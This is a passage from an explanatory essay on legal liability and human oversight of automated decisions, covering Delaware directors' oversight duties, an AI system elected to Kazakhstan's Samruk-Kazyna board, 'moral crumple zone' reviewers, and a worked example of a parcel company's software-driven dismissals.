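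In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to them, and must then pay attention to it. The state's Supreme Court applied this rule in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety, and the court allowed them to sue. By analogy, a lender's board that never asked for reports on whether its automated lending complied with discrimination law would be taking a legal risk.

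Directors are liable under this duty only if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no attempt at oversight. Delaware's courts have been reluctant to apply it to ordinary business risk. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors should have noticed the bank's exposure to bad mortgages. A board that reads monthly reports on its pricing software and misjudges them is therefore unlikely to be liable for the loss. After Zillow overpaid for houses, its investors sued over what the company had told them, not over the overpayment itself.

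### An AI system on the board

Neither Delaware nor UK law allows a company to appoint software as a director. Delaware requires every director to be a human being. A UK company needs at least one human director, and the others can be companies, but an AI system is not a legal person. One reason for such rules is that directors who neglect their duties can lose money, reputation and the right to run companies, whereas software cannot.

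The Kazakh government, the only shareholder of the national wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), published on 2 October, describes SKAI as an independent member "with voting rights". The system is built on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. IT specialists consulted by the news agency Fergana dismissed the appointment as "a publicity stunt".

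SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*. The attendance table does not show how it voted. The board decides by simple majority and had eight members at the end of the year, seven of them human. The AI's vote could therefore change the outcome only if the humans split four to three, when it could make the result either five to three or a tie. Its analysis might still have influenced the other members before they voted.

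The appointment of an AI to Samruk-Kazyna's board may not be lawful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund replied that a special law lets its shareholder elect the board. Ospanov answers that the special law covers who elects the directors, not who is eligible, so the general rule still applies.

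Directors are not allowed to delegate their work, yet somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and perhaps sign its ballots. In 2025, the board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee vote, which is valid only if enough members return a ballot. If a court ruled that SKAI's ballot did not count, a decision could fail for lack of a quorum.

Only a shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against the decision, could challenge it. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a lawsuit seems unlikely. But outside investors could lose money if one succeeded, and Ospanov advises them to ask the fund in advance for a written promise of compensation. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company avoided these problems by making its AI system, Aiden Insight, a board observer. It can analyse the discussion and make recommendations, but only the human directors vote.

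### The reviewer as a crumple zone

Requiring a person to be involved can also shift blame onto someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its autopilot switched off when its speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to take control in a situation that automation had left them little practice in handling.

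Ben Green makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, which fits the experiments in which reviewers stopped checking or overrode the machine at the wrong moments. In his view, the policies then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and by shifting responsibility from the officials who chose it to the employees who use it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before using the algorithm.

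The person who signs a decision may not be the one who controls it, as a recent US case shows, although it concerned a government agency rather than a business. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency used ChatGPT to select humanities grants for cancellation. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the chair of the agency responsible for the grants signed the notices. But the court found that the department's staff had effectively made the decisions and overruled the agency's leaders, according to LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026). The court declared the cancellations unlawful.

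Defenders of the present law can reply that a company's liability does not depend on a reviewer. Nobody reviewed the chatbot's answers at Air Canada or Aesthetify, and both companies lost. If an employee had approved the answers, the companies would still have been liable, because employers are generally liable for their employees' mistakes at work. A company therefore can't avoid paying damages by appointing somebody to click "approve", so it has a financial reason to find oversight that works.

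### An automated dismissal

Suppose a European parcel company employs 3,000 drivers, and each month its software recommends dismissing the 60 with the lowest scores. Nadia, who works in personnel, must approve each dismissal. She gets the list at three on a Friday and has to finish by five, which gives her two minutes per driver. She sees the scores but not the delivery records. One driver scored badly only because roadworks blocked part of his route for three weeks, and Nadia approves his dismissal with the rest.

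The driver's claim is against the company. In most European countries an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss someone, and a score distorted by roadworks is a poor reason. Nadia's approval would not help the company under Article 22 either. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. From December 2027, the parcel company would probably also break the AI Act, because Nadia lacks the information and time to oversee the system effectively.

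So the reply holds for compensation. But Elish's objection is about blame, and the company can still deal with the scandal by disciplining Nadia for not checking properly. It can announce better training for reviewers and keep the same software, list and deadline. Neither the driver's lawsuit nor his compensation would prevent that. A court or regulator could make it harder by asking who set the deadline, what Nadia could see and how many dismissals she had ever stopped.

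Liability may also be too low to give a company a financial reason to review dismissals properly. Suppose 36 of the 720 dismissals a year (5%) are mistakes, and a quarter of those drivers sue and win €12,000 each. The company pays €108,000 a year in damages. A reviewer who spent two hours on each case, at €40 an hour, would cost €57,600. If that prevented half of the mistakes, the company would save €54,000, so it would be slightly cheaper to let the other 18 mistaken dismissals happen each year than to review. If a third of the drivers sued, the review would pay for itself. This is an argument for requiring review by law where few people sue, provided the law also requires the reviewer to have enough time and information.

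The reply is weaker still in most of the United States, where employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so a mistaken dismissal may cost the company nothing. Krafton's executives could sue because they had negotiated a contract, which few parcel drivers do. A driver would have a case if the software discriminated, for example by giving lower scores to people who had taken medical leave, and might be able to sue the software's vendor as well. In California, the new privacy rules would also generally let the driver opt out of automated decisions or appeal to someone who could reverse the dismissal.

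The people at Andon Labs who reviewed Luna's dismissal of an employee had more control than Nadia, because they knew the case themselves.
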